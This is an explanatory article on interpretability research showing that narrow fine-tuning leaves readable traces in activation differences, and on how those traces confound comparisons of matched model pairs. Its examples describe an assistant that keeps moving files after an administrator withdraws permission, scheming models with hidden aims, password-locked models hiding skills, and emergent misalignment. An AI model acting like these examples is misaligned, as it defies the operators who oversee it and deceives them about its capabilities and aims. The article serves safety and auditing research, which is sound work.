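# Readable fine-tuning traces as a confound in comparisons of matched model pairs

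## What a comparison of two fine-tuned models is meant to show

To fine-tune a language model, a developer takes a model already trained on a very large body of general text and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its behavior matches the examples. When the examples all concern one topic or behavior, researchers call this narrow fine-tuning. They use it to make models with properties they choose, then study those models with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computation as well as its output.

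Some of these studies compare two fine-tuned models that behave alike. Researchers hope a tool will find a difference that the models' behavior does not show, for instance that one model has picked up a habit while the other has changed more thoroughly. But fine-tuning itself leaves traces inside a model, and a tool can respond to those instead of to the property under study.

### Two assistants that accept correction

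A developer may want an AI assistant to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. A corrigible assistant stops when told to and takes a new instruction without working around it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests a simple version of this property in a grid world, where an agent must cross a tile to reach its goal. The tile may shut the agent down unless the agent first presses a button that disables it. For language models, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes training for corrigibility, for instance with human feedback that rewards deference.

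Suppose two assistants start from the same original model, go through different fine-tuning, and both accept the correction in every training case. The shallow assistant has learned to comply when it sees familiar phrases from its training cases, such as "stop what you are doing". The deep assistant has acquired a disposition that also governs cases unlike any in its training. Each is halfway through moving a company's files when an administrator adds a line to the system log withdrawing permission for the move. Because the line isn't addressed to the assistant and contains none of the usual phrases, the shallow assistant keeps copying, while the deep assistant stops and asks.

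Depth, in this ordinary sense, is how far a trained change reaches beyond the cases that produced it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for facts, between "mere parroting" of a planted claim and a change that resembles genuine belief, and presents tests for telling which a model shows. A developer who tries the two assistants only on cases like the training cases cannot tell them apart, and nobody can write a test for every situation an assistant will meet in use. A tool that could identify the assistant with the deep change by examining its internals would therefore be very useful.

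### How fine-tuning changes the weights

There are several ways to produce such assistants, and the differences between them matter. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the examples are prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive piece of those answers. An SFT set for the shallow assistant might contain a few thousand short chats in which a user interrupts and the assistant complies.

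*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces DPO, a method that trains a model on prompts with one preferred and one rejected answer each. It raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. DPO scores an answer by how much likelier the model has become to give it, relative to a reference copy that is usually the model before this training. Training gives the most weight to pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Because the scores are relative to the reference copy, the objective limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, whereas plain SFT has no term for this.

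Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on documents instead of conversations. One claim that Slocum and colleagues planted this way was that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. Their procedure starts with a description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposes types of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers), generates ideas for documents of each type, and writes and revises them. The model being trained learns to predict the full text of these documents, much as it did with general text in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents for a single claim, added 40,000 ordinary web pages (a step called mixing), and put a marker in front of each synthetic document. Without the web pages and markers, the model brought up the planted claim too readily when answering unrelated questions. Quantities vary between studies.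 *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact and trained on them once.

SDF can install behavior as well as facts. The documents for the deep assistant might be news reports and manuals that describe an assistant deferring to its operators and explain why it does. They need not include any chats in which it defers.

Any of these methods can update every weight in the model, which is called full fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer values and was introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) in *LoRA*. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, so an input x yields W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. Only B and A change in training. Hu and colleagues report that for GPT-3, where a matrix can be 12,288 numbers wide, B may need only one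 or two columns. With two columns in B and two rows in A, they have about 49,000 entries in total, compared with about 151 million in a square matrix of that width. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original before the first training step.

### Activations and their differences

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a long word such as "photoperiodism" may take several. For each token the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector and adds to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens, and another, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms what is there. The vector is therefore a running sum, known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the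 field, credit this view to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and write the sum after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector. The value of this sum at one layer and one token position is what "activation" means from here on.

Give the same text to the original model and to the fine-tuned one, pick the same layer and the same token position in both, and subtract:

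δ = h_ft − h_base.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) defines this as the activation difference. If the text is a paragraph about train timetables, both activations contain a lot of information about trains, and the subtraction removes what they have in common. The difference is zero at every position of every text before fine-tuning begins, so anything it contains afterwards comes from fine-tuning. This makes it attractive for model diffing, which compares the internals of two models to study what training changed.

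The same fact also causes the difficulty, because "whatever fine-tuning put there" covers everything the training did, intended or not. The two assistants share an original model, so h_base drops out when we subtract one's activations from the other's: h_deep − h_shallow = δ_deep − δ_shallow. The result includes their difference in depth, if activations on that text reflect it, and every other difference between the two trainings.

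People cannot interpret a vector of several thousand numbers by reading it, so researchers use several methods to turn one into words. Four of these methods recur in this literature.

- The logit lens takes the matrix that a model uses at its last step, where it scores every possible next token, and applies it to an activation (or a difference) from an earlier layer. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the vector favors.
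- Patchscope inserts the vector into the model's own processing of a short prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", at the place of the question mark. The model tends to continue the pattern of repetition, so the token it produces next indicates what the vector encodes.
- Steering adds a scaled vector to the model's activations while it generates text. If the vector is associated with refusal, for example, the model may start to turn down requests that it would otherwise have met.
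- An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in plain language. A researcher can insert a difference vector and ask what the fine-tuning was about.

All four methods produce text rather than a measurement of depth. If a list of tokens for the deep assistant contains "defer" and "oversight", a researcher still has to argue from those words to a claim about how the assistant will act in a new case. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that a model does not necessarily use the information that a decoding method can recover from its activations.

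### Why researchers build models with known answers

Testing whether a tool works requires knowing the right answer in advance. For the behaviors that worry safety researchers most, such as deception, nobody has a supply of ordinary models with reliable labels. Researchers therefore create model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known behavior so that methods can be tested on them.

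One family of fine-tuned models plays a version of the word game Taboo, in which each model gives hints about a secret word without stating it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave an oracle the activations of these models and asked it for the word. Across twenty models, the oracle's accuracy was 21%, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Neither figure is high, but the researchers could measure accuracy only because they knew all the words.

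Such scores may not carry over to other models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that the practice assumes the organisms are representative enough of the models people deploy.

A test of depth needs more than one organism. A tool that labeled every model "deep" would be right about the deep assistant, and its error would show only on the shallow one. The two models must also be otherwise alike. If the deep assistant accepted correction in nearly every conversation and the shallow one in half of them, a tool could tell them apart by behavior alone, and so could a person who chatted with both. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, call such a difference a "central confounder" in comparisons between training methods. They therefore measure the expression rate, the share of responses to relevant prompts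 that show the trained behavior, and adjust the training until the rates are close.

Researchers who follow this reasoning want a matched pair, meaning two models as alike as possible except in the property under test, which here is depth. Models that match on how often they express a planted belief can still differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues show two model organisms that each express a planted belief about cake baking 71% of the time, but when given an ordinary chat question, one answers normally and the other starts repeating itself.

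### What the tool may have detected

A confound is a difference that accompanies the property under test and can produce the same result. In the textbook example, a survey may well find more lung cancer among heavy coffee drinkers, but they have also tended to smoke more, and smoking would produce the excess even if coffee did nothing. Researchers can correct for this by comparing coffee drinkers with people who smoke as much but don't drink coffee, but this works only for confounds they have thought to measure.

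In the comparison of the two assistants, depth corresponds to coffee, and smoking corresponds to whatever the developer must have done differently to produce the difference in depth. Suppose the shallow assistant came from SFT on a few thousand chats with stock phrases, and the deep one from SDF on 40,000 documents about oversight. Depth is then confounded with the format, vocabulary and quantity of the data, with the training objective, and possibly with damage to general ability, as in the pair that Wang and colleagues describe. Any of these could show in the activations. Vocabulary is an especially plausible candidate, because *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that the topic of narrow fine-tuning is often legible even while the model processes unrelated text.

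Suppose a tool sorts the two assistants correctly every time. It could be responding to depth or to the residue of 40,000 documents about oversight. Repeating the test on the same pair cannot settle which, because the two explanations predict the same answer on both models. They predict different answers on a third model that is shallow although it was trained on documents, or deep although it was trained on chats, and on a deployed assistant whose developers taught it to accept correction as one small part of a long and varied training. If the tool had relied on the residue of the documents, it would find no such residue in the deployed assistant, and nobody could have foreseen this problem from its perfect score on the pair.

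## August to October 2025: the training topic is read from unrelated text

Cloud and Slocum (2025) gave an early warning about this kind of residue in *Narrow finetuning is different*, which they posted on 5 August 2025 and labeled "an informal note". Part of the note describes a problem with models like those in the 450 °F cake experiments, which Slocum also led.

The note concerns a common kind of experiment in which researchers fine-tune a model narrowly, test it for something broad, such as a general disposition, and draw conclusions about the models that AI companies release. Those companies instead train their models on internet text and then on a diverse mixture of tasks. Cloud and Slocum give four reasons why the results might not carry over.

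### Why narrow training might produce odd models

The first reason is underspecification. Training reduces a model's loss, which measures its error on the training examples. If every example is a chat in which a user interrupts and the assistant stops, the loss doesn't depend on how the assistant behaves in other conversations. Training would do nothing to prevent it from getting worse at French or taking orders from strangers. The note's example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in conversations about other things.

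Salience matters more for interpretability. Training changes a model's internal representations to better predict the training data. When all the data concern one topic, the model may come to represent that topic too strongly, even in unrelated contexts. For example, an assistant trained on 40,000 documents about oversight might represent the concept of oversight during a conversation about cooking.

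Cloud and Slocum also suspect that what a model learns from narrow data is fragile, meaning that it holds up less well when the context changes and generalizes less to related tasks. This would be a problem for anyone trying to build the deep assistant by narrow fine-tuning. The note contains little evidence for this, but a commenter who had worked on password-locked models (models that hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password) supplied some. In a toy comparison, the fine-tuned version was more fragile than models trained from scratch. The commenter guessed that the original experiments had therefore understated, by a factor of two to ten, how many examples it takes to bring the hidden skill back. The fourth reason covers several technical matters, including the order of the data and the use of LoRA.

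Slocum had earlier wanted to use models with planted false facts as test cases for auditing, in which an investigator tries to discover what is unusual about a model without being told. The planted facts were so salient that the models kept bringing them up, which made the test too easy. Two interpretability researchers, Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, then applied the logit lens to the models' activations and found signs of the false facts even before anyone had asked a relevant question. The note describes such a model as always "thinking" about its false facts (quotation marks in the original). When Slocum's team later mixed in generic text, the planted fact seemed less salient, although the new models still believed it.

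Cloud and Slocum do not want researchers to give up narrow fine-tuning. They argue that some phenomena are understood well enough to predict what other kinds of training would do. Their example is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference by training on number sequences written by that other model. The theory suggests that this effect would, under specific conditions, persist in other training settings. Some deployed models are also trained narrowly. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data, and even the later training of frontier models is probably much narrower than their pretraining.

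The oddities of narrow fine-tuning might also appear in future misaligned models. A scheming model, one that pursues aims it hides from its developers, might have those aims active even in conversations that give it no reason to scheme. A model organism with a conspicuous trace would then fairly represent the models researchers worry about. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that every trace is an artifact.

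Another commenter went further and objected that all language model training except pretraining is narrow, and that frontier models show the same problems. Part of this objection can be tested. If ordinary chat training is narrow in the relevant sense, it should leave a readable trace too.

### Ten thousand texts, one average

Minder, Dumas and Slocum, with Neel Nanda and others, turned the quick logit-lens check into a systematic study. They published a first account on 5 September 2025 and the full paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, in October. The paper was revised in March 2026 and is on the program of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

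Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), requires the fine-tuned model, the model it started from, and text unrelated to the fine-tuning. It does not require the fine-tuning data. The researchers ran both models on 10,000 samples from a large public collection of web text and recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each sample.

The first five tokens of a random web page contain very little information. A passage might begin "The train to Leeds leaves", and since these models process text from left to right, the activation at the first position cannot depend on anything after "The". If the activations at these positions point to cake baking, something other than the text must be causing it.

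On any one passage, the activation difference is a mixture. Write δ_{i,j} for the difference on text i at position j, and split it into a part s_j that is the same for every text and a part ε_{i,j} that depends on the text:

δ_{i,j} = s_j + ε_{i,j}.

ADL averages this over N = 10,000 texts, separately for each position:

δ̄_j = (1/N) Σ_i δ_{i,j} = s_j + (1/N) Σ_i ε_{i,j}.

Averaging over the 10,000 texts leaves the shared part unchanged, because it is the same vector for every text. The text-specific parts point in different directions and mostly cancel. If the texts are independent samples, the average of these parts is typically 1/√N as long as one text's part, or 1/100 as long for N = 10,000. Suppose the text-specific part is five times as long as the shared part on a single web page. After averaging, it is only a twentieth as long as the shared part.

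Averaging also loses differences that appear only in rare contexts. Suppose the deep assistant's activations differ from the original model's mainly when somebody withdraws a permission. Hardly any of 10,000 web pages will include this in their first five tokens, so the difference contributes almost nothing to δ̄_j. The average retains the changes that fine-tuning makes to the activations regardless of the text.

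A commenter on the September post asked whether the shift was independent of context, and one of the post's authors replied that it mostly was. The author had taken a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the cake documents, and compared the average differences at the first 256 positions with one another. They were similar in direction at every position except the first. The first token is a special case in many language models because other tokens direct a lot of spare attention to it (researchers call it an attention sink) and its activation is unusually large.

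### Turning the average into words

The researchers used the logit lens, Patchscope and steering to interpret each vector δ̄_j. Patchscope gave clearer results than the logit lens, but its output depends on how strongly one inserts the vector into the prompt. The researchers first rescaled the vector to the typical length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer, excluding the first three tokens because their activations are often abnormally long. They then tried 30 multipliers between 0.5 and 200. From the resulting lists of tokens, another language model, GPT-5 mini, chose the multiplier whose tokens were the most coherent as a group, without any information about the fine-tuning.

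The words in the prompt can also affect the answer. To reduce this effect, the researchers ran three prompts with different words ("man", "1135" and "hello" in one; "bear", "42" and "blue" in another) and kept only tokens that ranked high in all three.

To score the result, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a description of the fine-tuning and a list of frequent tokens from the fine-tuning data, and asked which of the top 20 tokens were relevant. Generic words and punctuation did not count. They repeated this three times with the tokens in a different order, and a token passed only if GPT-5 mini judged it relevant every time. They define token relevance as the share of tokens that passed, and report it for the best of the positions they examined. For comparison, they ran the same test on each model's average activations without any subtraction.

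For a model trained on the false cake documents, the difference at the first token gave "Cake", "Culinary" and "masterful". The first two words name the topic. The third probably reflects the documents' tone, because a language model generated them from a description that opens with "Mastering the perfect cake" and repeatedly mentions the habits of professional bakers. None of the words indicates that the advice was false.

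The researchers also tested the same vectors by steering the fine-tuned model. They added a scaled δ̄_j to its activations at every token while it answered 20 fixed prompts unrelated to the training, such as a request for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They looked for the largest scale at which a language model, again acting as judge, still rated the answers as coherent English. They then used a separate model to convert the answers and samples of the fine-tuning data into vectors that represent their meaning, to measure how similar they were.

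Steered answers were much closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones, in both format and topic. In an early experiment, which the September post's author mentions only in the comments, the team added the vector to the original model instead. That model began to write "scientific" documents about cake baking, but without the false facts. This is one informal observation, but if it holds more widely, the vector carries the subject and genre of the training documents, while the planted claims depend on other changes in the weights. Reading the vector would then show what the documents were about but very little about how firmly the model believes their claims.

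### Thirty-three model organisms

The researchers tested 33 organisms, built on seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty of them came from synthetic document fine-tuning, with five false claims planted in each of four models. Besides the cake advice, the claims were that

- Kansas voters had approved the removal of abortion rights protections in 2022, when in fact they had rejected it
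- a committee advising the US drug regulator had unanimously backed a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease
- Roman concrete gets stronger by absorbing methane
- programmers routinely write "ignore below" above messy code so that reviewers skip it.

Six organisms showed emergent misalignment. Other researchers had made them by training two models on bad medical advice, encouragement of extreme sports, or risky financial advice. Another six played the Taboo game, with "smile", "leaf" and "gold" as the secret words. The last was a subliminal-learning model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. It was the only openly available model of its kind that showed its preference reliably, so any result about subliminal learning here is based on one model.

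The synthetic documents weigh heavily in the overall percentages because of the choice of organisms. The 20 document-trained models are also not independent cases, since they come from training each of four models on the same five sets of claims.

Across the organisms, 4 to 16 of the top 20 Patchscope tokens (20% to 80%) were relevant to the fine-tuning. The averages of the unsubtracted activations yielded far fewer relevant tokens, with one exception. In a small Gemma model, the first position is a start-of-text marker, and Patchscope turned it into coding tokens even when the activations came from the original model. Those tokens looked relevant for the organism trained on the "ignore below" claim, and without the comparison they could have been mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning.

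The percentages depend on the grader. When Minder and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, both marked fewer tokens as relevant than GPT-5 mini, the grader behind the 20% to 80% range. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three still found many more relevant tokens in the activation difference than in the activations of either model alone.

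### Can an investigator identify the fine-tuning?

Another weakness of token relevance is that the grader knows the right answer when looking at the tokens. A person who already knows that the topic is cake will notice "Culinary". To test whether the readouts would help someone who didn't know the topic, the researchers gave them to an interpretability agent, a language model (GPT-5) instructed to work out the purpose of a model's fine-tuning.

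The agent received the top 20 tokens from both the logit lens and Patchscope at each of the five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. It could ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions side by side, and then had to submit a description of the fine-tuning. A competing "black-box" agent received the unsteered answers and could also ask questions, but had no access to the models' internals. Each agent made five attempts per organism.

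GPT-5 mini then graded every description from 1 to 5, with separate criteria for each type of organism. A 1 always means no correct information. For the document-trained models, a 2 requires the rough topic, and a 3 requires the exact topic and at least one planted claim in general terms. A 4 requires about a quarter of the claims in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. For the cake documents, an agent that wrote "false baking advice" would get a 2. These documents contain seven main claims, so the agent could reach a 4 by also discovering the oven temperature of 450 °F.

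Grades for the other types work similarly. For the cat-loving model, any animal-related word earns a 2, while a 5 requires stating that training made the model love cats. For emergent misalignment, a 2 requires naming the topic of the advice or noting that the model gives advice in a peculiar way, and a 4 requires naming the topic and recognizing that something about the training is unsafe.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
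|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With ADL and five questions, the agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for all but three organisms. It did well even when it could not ask any questions. The 1% in the last row probably counts individual attempts, since one organism out of 33 would be 3%. The September post has higher figures for the ADL agent (97% and 60%), from one run with a different model, GPT-5 Chat, as the agent.

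ADL can reveal more than the training topic, but not reliably. Grade 2 is a low bar, and the 91% mostly shows that the agent could identify topics. The agent gave any detail about the planted claims or the changed behavior in fewer than a third of organisms, and some of that detail could have come from the five questions rather than the activations. Without questions, the agent recognized from the readouts that training had made the Qwen model love cats. It detected bad training data or abnormal behavior in three of the six misaligned models.

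The black-box agent did very well on the Taboo models because those models openly talk about the game they learned to play. Activations add less when a model's behavior already reveals the answer. The large gap in the table comes from organisms that behave normally on most prompts and show anything unusual only when asked the right question.

Minder and colleagues also checked how much their choice of language models affected the results. They repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with two additional graders, then fitted a statistical model to all the grades. Access to ADL had the largest positive effect. The differences between the two agents, and between the three graders, were too small to distinguish from zero. The graders' agreement score was 0.81 on these descriptions, higher than on single tokens. However, all the graders were language models, so they could agree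 and still share a flaw.

### Later tokens, other layers and an older original

The researchers followed the trace up to position 128 and found that the first five tokens are not essential, since later positions also carry some information about the fine-tuning, though generally less. An agent given the readouts for a single position did about equally well on any of the first few, and less consistently on later ones. The best position varies by model and organism.

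In two small models with three of the planted claims, the researchers compared layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, as well as the last one. Relevant tokens became more frequent towards the end, which makes sense because the last layer is used to predict the next token, but steering worked best in the middle. Looking only at the last layer may therefore give a clearer list of words from a vector that is less useful for producing text.

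Most of the organisms had been fine-tuned with LoRA, which Cloud and Slocum had listed among the possible sources of odd behavior. Full fine-tuning of three models on three of the claims produced a slightly stronger trace, so LoRA is not the cause. In the small Gemma model, full fine-tuning left a trace so strong that Patchscope found relevant tokens in the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the original model's activations. An interpretability tool without access to the original model could detect such a trace.

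The most demanding variation changed which model served as the "original". For most of the organisms, it was a chat model that had already been through a company's instruction and safety training, so the difference between the two models contained only the narrow fine-tuning. This is convenient but unusual. In practice, an investigator may have only the base model for comparison, which has been pretrained but hasn't yet learned to chat. The difference then also includes everything the company did to make the model into an assistant.

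The researchers made this comparison on all five planted claims, using two small models from the Qwen and Llama families. The trace was weaker but still clear, and the agent's grades did not change significantly. Minder and colleagues conclude that the narrow training leaves a disproportionate trace. They relate this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to overwrite old learning with new.

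Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Chat training may add little to the average difference that Patchscope or steering can make legible. If so, including it adds noise to the vector but no competing topic, and the agent will still identify the narrow topic. Either way, a long history of other training does not hide the trace from ADL as long as the narrow fine-tuning comes last.

### What broad fine-tuning leaves behind

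The commenter's objection raised the question of whether chat training leaves a readable trace of its own, and the researchers tested this directly. They took three models, one from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family, and compared each base model with the chat version its developer had released. The test involved no narrow fine-tuning. Because the companies have not published their chat training data, the researchers measured similarity against Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, as a substitute.

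The activation differences did no better than the baselines except at one position in the Qwen model, where the grader accepted seven Chinese tokens with meanings such as "under the condition" and "on the basis of". The researchers could not tell whether these phrases had been common in the training data, so they could not say whether the result was meaningful.

This is good evidence that chat training leaves no topic for ADL to find, but weaker evidence that it leaves no constant shift, because the measurements favored a null result. Chat data has no single topic for tokens to match, and the relevance grader's instructions excluded general chat tokens such as "user" even when the training data consisted of chats. In the steering test, the model was already a chat model answering chat prompts, so its unsteered answers resembled chat data and steering could do little to increase the resemblance.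 Both tests could have missed a shift towards politeness or a more orderly layout, even if it was present on every text.

The researchers looked at three models whose training data was more focused than chat data but more varied than a set of documents about one false claim. All three were versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images as well as text. Another group had adapted them to answer questions about biomedical pictures, food, or satellite and aerial photographs. Each of these training sets has a subject, but its examples are much less alike than the synthetic documents are. Token relevance was close to the baseline, but steering still moved the answers slightly towards the training data.

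Even with this faint trace, an ADL agent allowed no questions clearly outperformed the black-box agent allowed 50. When allowed five questions, it did worse and was about level with the black-box agents. The researchers read its working and found that it had often noticed the right subject in the readouts and then got sidetracked. It could send only text, so it described an imaginary picture and asked both models to describe it back, which they did in much the same way. The researchers found by hand that they could distinguish the models by writing "Tell me about this image" and attaching nothing. The original model usually refused because there was no image, whereas the fine-tuned one often described something from its training subject.

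Minder and colleagues conclude that readable traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning. The domain models suggest that traces fade gradually as the training examples become more varied, although three versions of one small model cannot establish the shape of that relationship. The results favor Cloud and Slocum on the commenter's objection because, as far as ADL can detect, the later training of released chat models is not narrow in the way that makes a planted fact readable on every web page the model processes.

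Narrow organisms may therefore be poor stand-ins for models with ordinary post-training. In 2026, other researchers began using ADL to score the quality of the organisms they built. Minder and colleagues suspected that the cause was overfitting to examples that all share one subject. They tested this by removing the shift while a model processed text and by mixing unrelated data into its training.

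## Why the trace forms, and the first remedy

Ideally, fine-tuning on documents about cake would change a model only when cake is the subject. Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift on all other text is a form of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data at the expense of its performance on other data. Every document in a narrow set shares one subject, so a model whose activations always represent that subject predicts all of them a little better. The set contains nothing on other subjects, so training never penalizes the model for predicting cake where it doesn't belong.

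A calculation with invented numbers shows why this lowers the training loss. A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that after "The" at the start of a text, the original model gives "cake" a probability of 0.001, which is about right for web pages. In the training documents, "cake" comes next one time in 20. Raising its probability to 0.05 cuts the loss from 6.9 to 3.0 when "cake" follows. The extra probability comes from the other words, so the loss rises by 0.05 when one of them follows. On the training documents, the change lowers the loss by an average of about 0.15 per token of this kind. On web pages it would raise the average loss by about 0.05, but the training set contains no web pages.

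A more selective model could raise p only in texts about baking. It would predict web pages better and the training documents just as well, so both models would have the same training loss. Selectivity isn't possible at the first few tokens. After "The", nothing yet indicates the subject, so a model can predict cake documents better only by raising p from the start of every text. This could help explain why the trace is already readable in the opening words of a random web page.

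"Overfitting" here means that the model does worse only on unrelated text. The term usually describes a model that has memorized its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same kind. A constant shift towards cake would also help with cake documents the model has never seen, so a developer who tested it on held-out cake documents would not notice the problem.

### Removing the trace while the model runs

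If the hypothesis is right, removing the shift should make a model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. To test this, Minder and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text. At every token, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference and replaced it with the corresponding part of the original model's activation. With d for the average difference, the new activation is

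h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = d dᵀ / ‖d‖².

Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part along d, and multiplying by I − P keeps the rest. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the effect. Let d = (3, 4), h_ft = (5, 5) and h_base = (1, 2). The squared length of d is 25.

- The part of h_ft along d is (3·5 + 4·5)/25 = 1.4 times d, or (4.2, 5.6). Taking it away leaves (0.8, −0.6).
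- The part of h_base along d is (3·1 + 4·2)/25 = 0.44 times d, or (1.32, 1.76).
- Adding this to what was left of h_ft gives h̃ = (2.12, 1.16).

The result agrees with the original model along d and with the fine-tuned model at right angles to d. Deleting the part along d instead would have left (0.8, −0.6) and also removed whatever the original model represented in that direction, which for a cake direction might include ordinary knowledge of baking.

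The researchers measured how much this replacement changed the loss in three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, averaging over three planted claims. The loss on the training documents rose in all three models, so they had been using the shift to predict those documents. On ordinary text, the loss fell for Qwen and Llama but rose slightly for Gemma.

Replacing activations along any direction might harm a running model, so these numbers need a baseline. Minder and colleagues ran the original model on chat text, picked two tokens at random and subtracted one activation from the other. They drew 64 such differences. Because the model produced both activations, their difference probably lies among directions the model uses. A random vector would be a poor baseline because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it may point in a direction that later layers hardly use, and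 replacement along it would then seem harmless for that reason alone. Replacement along the 64 differences generally changed the loss very little.

In Gemma, however, the random differences did more harm, and on ordinary text removing the trace had about as large an effect as they did. The researchers attribute this to how far fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations from the original model's. When two models represent the same text very differently, putting part of one model's activations into the other is disruptive in any direction, which could hide a benefit from removing the trace. Gemma's result on ordinary text therefore neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis. On the training documents, removing the trace raised Gemma's loss much more than the random differences did.

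The rise in loss on the training documents is weak evidence by itself, because removing d would also raise that loss if d carried the planted claims and not a general expectation of cake. The fall in loss on ordinary text is stronger evidence, because it means fine-tuning had made the models worse at predicting web pages and some of that damage lay along d. But this evidence comes from only two small models.

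### When a constant shift does the work

In the comments on the September post, one author confirmed that the shift is mostly independent of context and explained how the team found it. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to activation differences on unrelated text. A single direction dominated, largely because of the huge activation at the first token.

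Two months before that post, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) had reported something similar in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They were working on a different question, how models draw conclusions that no single training example contains. For instance, a model trained on many examples of choosing a risky option over a safe one can describe itself as risk-seeking, and a model trained on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities can name the city.

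The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on such tasks, using LoRA on a single layer for most of their analysis, and recorded the vector that LoRA added at each token. For each task, they compared these vectors at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. In nearly all of the 780 possible pairs, the two vectors lay along almost the same line. LoRA pushed the model's activations in one direction or its opposite whether the text concerned risky choices or naval history, though the size of the push could vary.

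This push accounted for at least part of what the model had learned. When the researchers extracted a fixed vector from LoRA's output and added it to the original model, the model showed some of the trained behavior, although less consistently than with LoRA itself. They also trained single vectors without LoRA, and these did as well as LoRA or better on the tests of risk, cities and functions. They suggest that the original model already represents a concept such as risk and uses it in many situations, so a push towards the concept changes the model's behavior in all of them.

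Their results don't show that all fine-tuning amounts to a constant shift. For the cities and for a similar task with anonymized Python functions, the researchers added the trained vector only at the tokens of the code name, so it did not affect the model on text without that name. They also had only one unrelated passage, compared with the 10,000 web texts used for ADL.

In one of their experiments, the researchers taught a model to choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger, using a fixed vector that they added at the last token whether or not the trigger was present. They have preliminary evidence that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last one attends to, which lets the trigger affect the choice. The deep assistant's habit of stopping when someone withdraws permission could in principle rest on a similar constant shift. Averaging over random text would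 then retain part of what makes the assistant deep, along with the subject of its training documents.

A constant shift can also be hard to put into words. The logit lens turned the vector of the model trained to be safe into "lowering", "cautious" and words for reduction in several languages, along with the unrelated word "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo yielded fragments such as "teger" and "URI". A tool that compares activations without translating them into words could still use an unreadable shift to tell two models apart.

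Later evidence suggests the shift is not always so uniform. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared how narrow fine-tuning changed activations on training prompts and on test prompts, and found the changes moderately to highly similar. Much of the change therefore carried over to other prompts, but some depended on the input.

### Why training leaves out the condition

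In the cake example, a selective model was assumed to fit the training documents as well as an unselective one, but in practice it may fit them worse. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, studied this using emergent misalignment. A model trained on bad advice in one area could learn to behave badly only in that area, which they call the narrow solution, or in general.

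In the team's early experiments, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. To get the narrow solution, the researchers had to add a penalty based on KL divergence on questions outside medicine. KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned again.

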